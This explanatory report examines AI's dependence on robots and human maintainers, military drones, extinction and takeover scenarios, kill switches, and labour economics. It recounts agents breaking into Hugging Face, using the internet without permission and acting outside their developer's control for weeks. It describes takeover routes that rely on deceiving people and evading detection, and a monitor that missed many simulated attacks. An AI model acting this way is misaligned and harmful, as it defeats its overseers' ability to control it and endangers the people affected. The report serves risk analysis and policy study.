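General-purpose language models have also become useful for directing robots. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Nine models wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it upright. After five practice runs at each task, the models faced new room layouts and lighting. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse,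 but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed five dishes in total. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

Even so, a language model can sometimes do what a specialised robot model can't. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a simulated housework competition. The team used an agent based on GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the 100 tasks because it had solved some that the team's trained model could not.

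Real workplaces demand high reliability. Roboticists interviewed for *Where Autonomy Works*, a February survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), said that warehouse robots that pick up and move goods succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. These robots work in places designed around them. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52 per cent on a set of difficult household tasks, such as turning a key. No robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture, and in the closest attempt a person drove in the screws.

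### Claude and the robot dog

A language model can control a robot indirectly by writing the program that operates it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much this helps beginners. In August 2025 the company randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program they had written, and finally with no human steering.

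The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without it believed a false claim online, rejected the easiest method and needed a hint from the organisers. But the team without Claude was quicker to write a steering program and to track the robot's position, partly because the team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code and pursued several distractions.

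Claude's team also told its robot to walk at a metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot just in time. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball by itself.

In the follow-up, *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, do the programming alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first request and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, Claude took under 10 minutes on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that hadn't. Claude also failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but it couldn't correct the ball's course with gentle nudges, as people had done with a hand controller.

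The original experiment had only two teams, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is. The follow-up is stronger evidence of a change, because when Anthropic tested whether its best model could do the work alone in 2025, the model got stuck connecting to the robot. Neither experiment tested Claude on the hardest part of the engineering, since the manufacturer had already programmed the robot to walk.

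### Robots and vehicles in use

Companies installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number at work in factories to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat fixed movements, so an AI that gained control of one could do little with it beyond the work the robot was built and placed to do. Companies also bought almost 250,000 service robots for professional use that year, most often for transport and logistics.

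Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, many of them to researchers and for demonstrations.

Driverless taxis are rarer still, but they do useful work all day. Waymo, Google's sister company, told American regulators in December 2025 that a software recall covered 3,067 of its vehicles. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Both figures are a year old, and both companies were expanding.

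Military drones are far more numerous than humanoids or driverless taxis. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones that year, which pilots fly by watching video from the drone's camera. An attacker who breaks into connected machines of any kind can use them without building or maintaining them.

Moving around is easier for robots than handling objects because small errors matter less. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

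### Hands or software

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the software that controls them is a larger obstacle than their bodies. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, expects the bodies to be a problem for much longer. He points to the human hand, which has a great many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold an object without crushing it. He also doubts that a robot could match a human body's energy efficiency, or work for decades as a person does.

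In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that developers can't teach robots to be dexterous from video because video leaves out what the human hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors detect. He also warns that a large walking robot is dangerous to stand near because it uses a lot of energy to stay upright and can hurt somebody if it falls.

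Recent results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. In September 2025, Holson set 15 household challenges for robots, expecting some to require a sense of touch. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months using only cameras. When a robot spreads peanut butter, for example, a camera on its wrist shows how much the knife bends and the bread compresses, and the model can infer the force from that. But Holson cautions that the same robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards handling such variety seems to require about ten times as much data.

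Teleoperation is a useful test of Cotra's view. If a person can do a task by steering a robot, its body is good enough for that task, and any remaining failure is due to the software. Every successful recording used to train a VLA therefore shows a task that the robot's body can do. Better software can also greatly improve a robot's performance without any change to its body. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which robotic arms had to stand three bottles upright. With new control software and the same AI model, the arms went from 5 successes in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. But people tend to record tasks that the robot's body can do, so successful recordings don't show how many other tasks would need better hands. They also don't show how long parts such as elbow motors last.

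Lee bases much of his case on two machines that already worked well. One was Starship's delivery robot, a simple box on wheels. About six years before the interview, he watched these robots carry lunches around George Mason University at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of unreliability, repair labour and thin profits.

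Holson's other example is Waymo. Ten years ago its software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent, which meant cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Waymo then needed factories and permits as well. Holson notes that it was driving on public roads in 2009, but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

Cotra cites self-driving cars as evidence for her view, because software held them back more than the cars themselves did. The Waymo example therefore supports her view of the cause but Lee's view of the delay, while the Starship example supports Lee's view of both the cause and the delay.

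Cost also supports Lee's argument. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) reports an Anthropic study which found that robots could already do 74 per cent of the hours of physical work in the United States, mostly in places built around the robot, but were competitive on cost for only 0.3 per cent of tasks. One was packing goods by hand, where a robot cost $45,400 a year and a worker $49,000. Robots cost roughly four to six times as much as human welders, cleaners and dishwashers. If robot costs fell by 3 per cent a year, the historical rate for equipment, a robot that costs four times as much as a worker would take about 45 years to match the worker's cost at today's wages. At 15 per cent a year, it would take about nine.

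The evidence suggests that software causes most of today's failures at tasks a robot's body can do, while price and repairs slow the spread of even capable robots. Better AI could fix those failures quickly, but it would lower costs only indirectly, for instance if fewer people had to supervise each robot. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would still be very useful, since people could fit machines with bigger knobs.

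### From thousands of humanoids to 100 million

Cotra asks what would happen if humanoid production grew steadily from about 10,000 a year. If output doubles each year, the total made after *n* years is 10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1). If it triples, the total is 10,000 × (3ⁿ − 1) ÷ 2. Counting from the end of the first year, reaching 100 million takes:

- about 12 years if output doubles every year
- about 8 years if it triples

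If annual production doubled every year from 2025, it would total about 41 million humanoids by the end of 2036, and if it tripled, the total would reach 100 million around the end of 2033. Sustained growth could end the shortage of robots within about ten years, so today's small numbers don't show that a lack of robots will keep limiting AI.

The calculation leaves out breakdowns, parts and demand. If humanoid robots each lasted two years, factories would have to make 50 million a year to keep 100 million working. That is more than half the number of cars, lorries and buses the world makes each year. Lee imagines a worse case, in which an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot must go back to the factory.

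Production of parts would have to grow just as fast. Unitree's G1, a small humanoid, has 29 joints, so 50 million similar robots a year would need about 1.5 billion joint motors, along with batteries, gears and the materials to make them.

Somebody must also want to buy these robots. At the G1's price of $13,500, 50 million would cost $675 billion. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026), the market for industrial robot installations had reached a record $16.7 billion, about a fortieth of that. Lee thinks that for most tasks a simpler robot fixed to the floor, with a person to bring it parts, will be cheaper than a humanoid. Constantin admits in *Rethinking AI* that she had thought nobody would put serious money into AI-trained robots, but then the humanoid maker Figure AI raised $675 million. Investment can pay for factories, but customers will keep buying robots only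 if they are worth the price.

Annual doubling would also be very fast for the robot industry. Installations of industrial robots grew by 11 per cent in 2025. At that rate, they double every six to seven years. New products often grow faster than established ones, but their growth usually slows within a decade.

### Why weapons need less skill than housework

A robot that unloads a dishwasher has to grip wet glasses without dropping or breaking them, and it has to do so thousands of times to be worth buying. An attack drone only has to fly through open air and get close to a target, and its explosive makes up for a small miss. Durability hardly matters because the drone touches nothing until the end and has to work only once.

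Military users can also tolerate failures that would make a household robot useless. If each drone has a 40 per cent chance of hitting its target and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of five hits is

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92 per cent

In practice the chances are not independent, because jamming or bad weather can stop all five. Mistakes can also kill bystanders.

Language models can already do parts of this work. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested whether the models could write software for a small drone to find and follow a particular person in an office. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a reference program, written by people with AI help, on four of the five component tasks, though its average attempt reached that standard on only three. With the real drone, it was better than the reference program at detecting and following the person, but it built an inaccurate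 map of the office and flew the drone into a wall it had identified as a doorway. The test was slow, indoors and unarmed, so it doesn't show that the model could run a weapon on a battlefield.

### Who decides to fire

Most of the drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. Jamming can cut the radio link just before impact, so engineers have added software that steers the drone to a target the pilot has picked on the screen, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the success rate from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. She found that people still chose the targets. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. The share has probably grown since, because jamming gives both armies a strong reason to use AI guidance.

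Some weapons find their own targets. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any radar it detects. Ships' defensive guns can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow. In 2021, UN investigators wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator, but they didn't establish that any had killed anyone in that mode.

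Sexton (2025), in *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, writes that nearly all autonomous weapons involve a person who can either authorise a strike or override one. Authorisation gives the operator much more control, because if the operator is asleep or the link is down, a drone that needs approval does not attack, while one that the operator can only override does. American policy permits both arrangements, since a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a person's approval for every strike.

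Human approval is also a weaker check when one person supervises many machines. Suppose an operator oversees 20 drones, and each reports a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has 30 seconds on average for each decision, and may come to accept whatever the software recommends.

After Presidents Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", while Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. An earlier agreement, between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, was narrower but clearer, since it concerned human control over the decision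 to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 statements could cover every military use of AI, but they don't specify whether a person must approve each strike, and they provide no way to check compliance. They also don't bind Russia or Ukraine, which have the strongest reasons to let drones finish an attack without human involvement.

A hostile AI would still need people to arm, charge and position most drones. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 drones by remote control from lorries near Russian air bases, after its agents had spent about a year and a half preparing. An AI that took over an army's command software could use any such preparations the army had already made. A shortage of capable, affordable robots limits what AI can do in housework, but military drones already exist in millions. The limit on AI's use of weapons therefore depends much less on the supply of machines than on whether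 armed forces keep people in charge of firing and protect the software that carries their orders.

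## Whether AI can do without the people who keep it running

An AI that took over an army's drones would still need people to charge them and to keep its own computers running. This supports a middle position in the debate, which is that an AI without a body could cause blackouts, thefts or even mass deaths through equipment and institutions that already take digital instructions, but that extinction is much harder to cause. An AI that wanted to outlast humanity would have to wait until machines could do its maintainers' work.

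Someone who holds this view can agree with Blair Fix that AI would soon stop running without human help and still expect AI to cause catastrophes.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

In May 2025 the American research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They started from the idea that humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team did not count the collapse of society as extinction, and that they asked only whether an AI could kill all humans, not whether it would try.

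The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them. If an AI launched them all, the war would be among the worst catastrophes in history, but Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

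Disease is a more plausible route. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The RAND team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

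The third route is to heat the planet deliberately. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move towards the poles, but much stronger greenhouse gases exist. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that could disprove the team's hypothesis, but adds that what AI would contribute is unclear.

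Anyone attempting it would have serious difficulty keeping it secret. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported that air samples showed an unexpected rise of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of a banned ozone-destroying gas. Releasing 300 million tonnes over ten years would mean 30 million tonnes a year, about 2,300 times as much.

On any of these routes, the team concluded, an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

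- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. The AI would have to survive without maintainers because the last survivors would be the hardest to reach. By the time it had to hunt for them, most of the people who ran its power stations would be dead. According to the report, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" at that point.

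The study gives good reasons to think extinction is difficult to cause, but considering each route separately makes those reasons look stronger than they are. It acknowledges that an attacker could combine methods, and that a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster. It also examined only three routes, so its findings reveal little about weapons nobody has invented.

### Control first, extinction later

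The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce such risks, objects that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The group cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and led the Netherlands to surrender. Once people had permanently lost control, an AI could use any method of causing extinction and take as long as it needed.

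This criticism of the study is fair as far as the overall danger is concerned, because permanently losing control would be a disaster even if everyone lived. But the Rotterdam example understates how much force a conqueror needs. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb other cities. Britain did not surrender even though bombing killed about 43,000 of its civilians in 1940 and 1941, which was around seven times the Dutch toll at Rotterdam relative to each country's population.

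The German occupiers also relied on Dutch civil servants to run the country. An AI in control of a country would likewise depend on its people until machines could replace them. The group's objection therefore shows that AI could take control sooner than it could cause extinction, but AI would still need maintainers.

### What self-sufficient AI would need

In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no human labour. If every human suddenly died, they could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

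An AI would need constant repairs just to keep running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them with little human help, for example by restarting the work. But software alone cannot install new chips, so the supply of working chips would shrink as old ones failed.

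AIs could at first grow by making their own programs more efficient, so that the same hardware ran more copies. After that, they would need to make more hardware. In Cotra's account, robots would mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips using lithography machines. They would also build data centres and power stations. Each step depends on many others. The most advanced lithography machines contain more than 100,000 parts, and the robots themselves would need motors, batteries and spare parts.

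Being able to do all this would not be enough for AIs to do without people. If people were still running the power stations and then died, the AIs might not build robots to replace them in time. But Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate quickly once they can, because automation would be faster and cheaper.

She also points out that a growing AI industry could heat or pollute its surroundings. This weakens RAND's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate, since an AI indifferent to people might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. But an industry that large would need people until AI became self-sufficient.

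A later post on Planned Obsolescence names three stages of automation in an industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least some output by themselves, however slowly. At "parity", removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner now hinders the computer. Cotra writes that no major industry has ever reached even adequacy, because removing every worker would stop all production.

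An AI trying to survive without people would not need its robots to be as cheap as human workers. A robot too expensive for any company to buy could still keep a power station running, so high prices are a weaker reason to doubt that AI could sustain itself than to doubt that it could replace workers. However, someone has to build the robots first, and companies have little reason to build millions of machines that lose money.

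### Ten years or fifty

Cotra wrote in January that self-sufficient AI might arrive within five years and was more likely than not to arrive within ten. In his exchange with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median forecast is 50 years. Even after somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion that are cheap and easy to repair.

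Their main disagreement, apart from robots, is about tacit knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating chip production would be profitable, and that AIs may also learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would make a factory much faster, because he assumes most routine work there is already automated. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand for AI chips.

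In 2023 the chipmaker TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by about a year, citing a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan to help. The factory has since gone into production. This suggests that knowledge of how to run a chip factory is hard to transfer, but that a few years can be enough when experts are there to teach it. AIs would have to learn it from people while those people were still around, or rediscover it by trial and error, ruining many chips in the process.

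Cotra's forecast also relies on AI speeding up AI research. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's models need. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so the early steps are plausible. The later steps are conjecture, and even if they happen, mines and factories would still take time to build.

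She allows for another path, close to Yudkowsky's story, in which very intelligent systems skip ordinary robots and direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out but suspects it could take decades.

Both forecasts are informed judgements, and neither comes from a detailed model of the supply chain. Lee's scepticism fits the slow spread of driverless taxis and delivery robots better than Cotra's forecast does. But his forecast is about humanoid robots, and specialised machines could reduce the need for people long before they removed it. Even if Cotra is right, AI will probably depend on human labour for most of the period to 2036.

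### How many people AI needs

Cotra therefore wants researchers to track how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. Nobody has mapped in detail, as she asks, what people and robots each do at every stage of making and powering AI.

The number could fall a long way before reaching zero. Suppose AI now needs 30 million people. If machines took over a given share of their work, and employers reduced staff in proportion, the number still needed would be:

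- 300,000 at 99 per cent
- 30,000 at 99.9 per cent
- 3,000 at 99.99 per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire people for the rest, because the last part is expensive to automate. In this example, that would leave between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. They would be spread across the world, since a mine in Chile, for instance, needs someone on site. Lee doubts that thousands of people would be enough.

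An AI that relied on tens of millions of workers would also rely on much of civilisation, because those workers need food, housing, schools and some kind of functioning government. If the number it needed fell to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. The rest of humanity could then no longer stop the AI by refusing to work for it.

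The kind of work AI needs from people matters, as well as how many people it needs. Cotra asks about a population of AIs that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces, with the AIs supplying all the expertise. Lee thinks AI could run a society through people equipped like this a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. An AI could replace an unskilled worker who refused much more easily than it could replace one of the few engineers able to repair a lithography machine.

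### Who could unplug it

As long as AI needs electricity and people control the supply, they can probably shut it down. This is physically quite easy for a model that runs only in known data centres. The company that runs the model can stop it, the owner of the building can shut down the servers, and the electricity supplier can cut the power. But the most capable systems run across many computers, so they can't be shut down at a single point, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out.

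OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI monitor now alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the agent's activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

In the actual incident, people took far longer to notice the problem than they would have needed to stop it. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that most of the attacking agents stopped on 12 July for unknown reasons, and that Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, about seven weeks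 after the first sighting, and only because other agents had broken into its own computers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A quick shutdown does little to stop an attack nobody has noticed, and automatic monitoring still misses many attacks. Axios reports that in one Anthropic test, a monitor had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to spot. It caught eight of the attacks all ten times and never caught 20 of them.

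### Governments and shutdowns

The AI Kill Switch Act, which members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would let the US Department of Homeland Security order large developers to slow or stop their AI systems. It would also require developers to keep the ability to do so. Possible triggers include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour that causes ten deaths or $100 million of damage, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government could start with a milder step, such as disabling one of the system's abilities.

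The bill was still in committee in late November, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes large gaps in it. The bill would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only if their operators offer them to others and had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. It also leaves out incidents during structured tests. The Hugging Face attack began in such a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long if an attack spreads in hours. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately.

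Shutting down an AI would be much harder if copies were already running around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three extreme responses and finds none of them reliable. Setting off nuclear explosions in space to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses could wreck power grids and start a nuclear war. Shutting down the whole internet would disrupt essential services and probably be incomplete. Specialised AI tools released to fight the rogue system are speculative and might themselves escape control.

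Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would do less damage if officials can identify the targets, but he does not assess how well this would work. He also assumes a worst case in which the AI has already spread and can operate without maintainers. His findings are therefore of little use for judging an AI confined to its developer's servers, except in showing that it is much better to act while the AI is still there.

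Officials might not know that an AI was behind an attack. RAND ran four two-hour exercises in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a huge cyberattack. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents out of human control had caused it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Participants also said the United States had no adequate plan or capability for finding compromised systems and shutting them down. An invented scenario can't show how likely such an attack is, but it can reveal missing preparations, and a government could make these in advance.

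Today's systems may be too weak for any of this to be necessary. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that they could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The safety report came out in February, before the Hugging Face attack. The attack was not a loss of control over society, but it showed that agents could act outside their developer's control for weeks.

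### When people depend on AI

Switching off an AI also becomes more expensive as people rely on it more. Suppose officials suspect that a widely used system is dangerous but aren't sure. Comparing average costs alone, they should shut it down if

chance that the danger is real > cost of shutting down ÷ harm avoided

If an AI system could do $10 billion of harm and shutting it down would cost $100 million, a 1 per cent chance of that harm is enough to justify a shutdown. If hospitals, banks and factories have come to rely on the system and a shutdown would cost $5 billion, officials would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of the harm. By the time they are that sure, they might have less time to act. Backup systems and older versions of the model reduce the cost of a shutdown, which makes it easier to shut the system down early.

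In farming, people and machines depend heavily on each other, and billions of people could not eat without the machines. Cotra estimates in Planned Obsolescence that removing all modern farm machinery would cut yields by well over 90 per cent, while removing all the people would cut them by 100 per cent.

Noah Smith fears that AI-written software could stop this machinery when few people remember how to repair it. In Noahpinion, he compares the danger to the breakdown of supply chains during the Covid pandemic, which happened because companies had cut spare capacity to make them more efficient.

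Unplugging AI would do far less immediate harm to food production if farm equipment could work offline. A tractor whose program an AI wrote last year would keep working if every data centre closed tonight, because the finished program runs on the tractor. Farmers would be in trouble only when it needed a repair. But a service that sends each decision to an AI model over the internet would stop at once.

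Smith hopes that a rival company's AI could repair the damage, but he notes that this would fail if the AIs all colluded or if the hostile one locked people out of the machines. It would also fail if officials had to switch off every advanced AI at once because they couldn't tell which ones were safe. Keeping some human programmers in practice and storing tested copies of old software would help in all of these cases. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues more generally that resilience should be a core part of any country's AI strategy.

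### Which dangers the need for people prevents

An AI that depends on people to maintain it has a reason to keep them alive only if it wants to keep running and plans far enough ahead. Even then, the reason lasts only until the AI has replacements for them, and it would not stop the AI from taking control and making them work for it. It also doesn't protect people whose work the AI doesn't need.

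A reckless system might not consider its own survival. An agent whose task ends in an hour loses nothing by its own standards if the electricity fails next week. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be mainly trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. The attack led OpenAI to pause some of its work on models and delay the release of Astra. If agents will act in ways that lead people to restrict them, their dependence on people can't be relied on to restrain them.

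Misuse requires even less of the AI. A terrorist who uses a model to help design a weapon needs it to run only until the weapon is ready, and may not care whether any computer works afterwards. In an accident, such as a faulty update to the software of thousands of power stations, nobody intends harm, so there is no plan that anyone would abandon out of self-interest.

In all these cases, the need for maintainers could still make extinction less likely. An AI that killed most of the people who kept it running would probably lose power before it could reach survivors in remote places. That would not prevent the earlier deaths, and the survivors would have to live without most of the machines that had supplied their food.

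## Whether physical work limits AI's effect on growth and jobs

Whether it is hostile or obedient, an AI without a body depends on people for physical work, including its own maintenance. People often confuse two economic claims based on this dependence. The first is that physical work limits the gains from AI, because cheap software can't make a country much richer while builders and nurses are scarce. The second is that physical work protects workers from losses, because they can always take the jobs that AI can't do.

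The need for physical work could limit AI's effect on growth without protecting people's jobs. If AI took over all of a country's bookkeeping, total output would hardly rise, because bookkeeping is a small part of the economy, but the bookkeepers would still lose their jobs. A shortage of nurses wouldn't help them much unless they could become nurses.

### How much work needs only a computer

Early in the Covid pandemic, Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, sorted all US occupations by whether people could do them entirely from home. They ruled out an occupation if, for example, most people in it worked outdoors every day. They found that 37 per cent of jobs qualified, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages because they tend to be better paid. Poorer countries had a smaller share. The two economists regard 37 per cent as an upper bound, according to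 Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*

Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to label every task in a US government database of occupations, and 34 per cent were labelled as remote. But only 13 per cent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks labelled as remote. An architect, for instance, draws at a computer but also visits the building site. An AI without a body could therefore do part of the work in many jobs, but all of it in relatively few.

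Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a much broader measure in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic's research institute. They class 62.4 per cent of American workers as working in "cognitive occupations", meaning management, professional, sales and office work. This group includes nurses, teachers and shop assistants, so the figure overstates how many people could do their whole job at a computer.

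AI does far less than any of these shares would allow. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affected tasks making up about 14 per cent of work, and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks:

0.14 × 0.10 = 1.4 per cent of all work

Even a perfect count of computer work wouldn't show how much output would rise if AI did all of it. Dingel and Neiman warn in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?* that the jobs people can do at home probably depend on the jobs they can't, and vice versa.

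### Weak links

Economists call a necessary task a weak link if it limits total output however well people or machines do the other tasks. Imagine an economy with only computer work, C, and physical work, P, both equal to 1 at the start. Suppose that

output = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/P)

Output also starts at 1. If AI multiplies computer work by 100, output rises to 2 ÷ (0.01 + 1), or 1.98. Even a million times as much computer work would leave output just below 2, because the amount of physical work hasn't increased. A building firm, for example, could have unlimited free drawings but no more bricklayers than before.

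Now suppose instead that

output = √(C × P)

This also starts at 1, but it reaches 10 when C is 100 and has no ceiling. Firms in this economy can more easily replace physical work with computer work. For example, better route planning can let a company deliver the same parcels with fewer drivers.

The two formulas differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another. If one input becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to the other, the elasticity is the percentage by which firms increase their use of it relative to the other. It is 0.5 in the first formula and 1 in the second. Below 1, extra computer work runs into a ceiling, and at 1 or above it doesn't. With C at 100, P still at 1 and both kinds of work equally important at the start, output rises to:

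- 1.26 at an elasticity of 0.25
- 1.98 at 0.5
- 10 at 1
- 41 at 4

Forecasts of growth are therefore very sensitive to this number, but nobody has measured it well directly for computer and physical work, so researchers borrow estimates from elsewhere. The review *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers in the United States. Epoch AI prefers figures for skilled and unskilled workers. Most of the 682 such estimates in one analysis lie between 1 and 3, but journals seem to have favoured lower results, so the true value may be nearer 4.

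Epoch AI's analysis also draws on data from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers went home and output fell by only 9.2 per cent between the end of 2019 and spring 2020. Fitting the formula to these data gives an elasticity of about 13, which the author says to take with "a huge grain of salt". The tasks that moved online were those best suited to it, so the data are little help in judging roofing or surgery. Government support also kept spending up. The comparison with skilled workers has a similar weakness, because nurses can do some of a doctor's work in a hospital, but neither can set a broken bone over a video link.

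The elasticity therefore seems more likely to be below 1 over the next few years. It could rise over decades as firms redesign products and workplaces to need less physical work.

### What happens when workers move

The ceiling also rises if displaced workers take physical jobs. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, has a default setting in which workers move freely to tasks that machines can't yet do, and another in which nobody moves. Bottlenecks are much weaker when workers can move. In the example above, if every office worker took a physical job, P would double to 2 and the ceiling would rise from 2 to 4.

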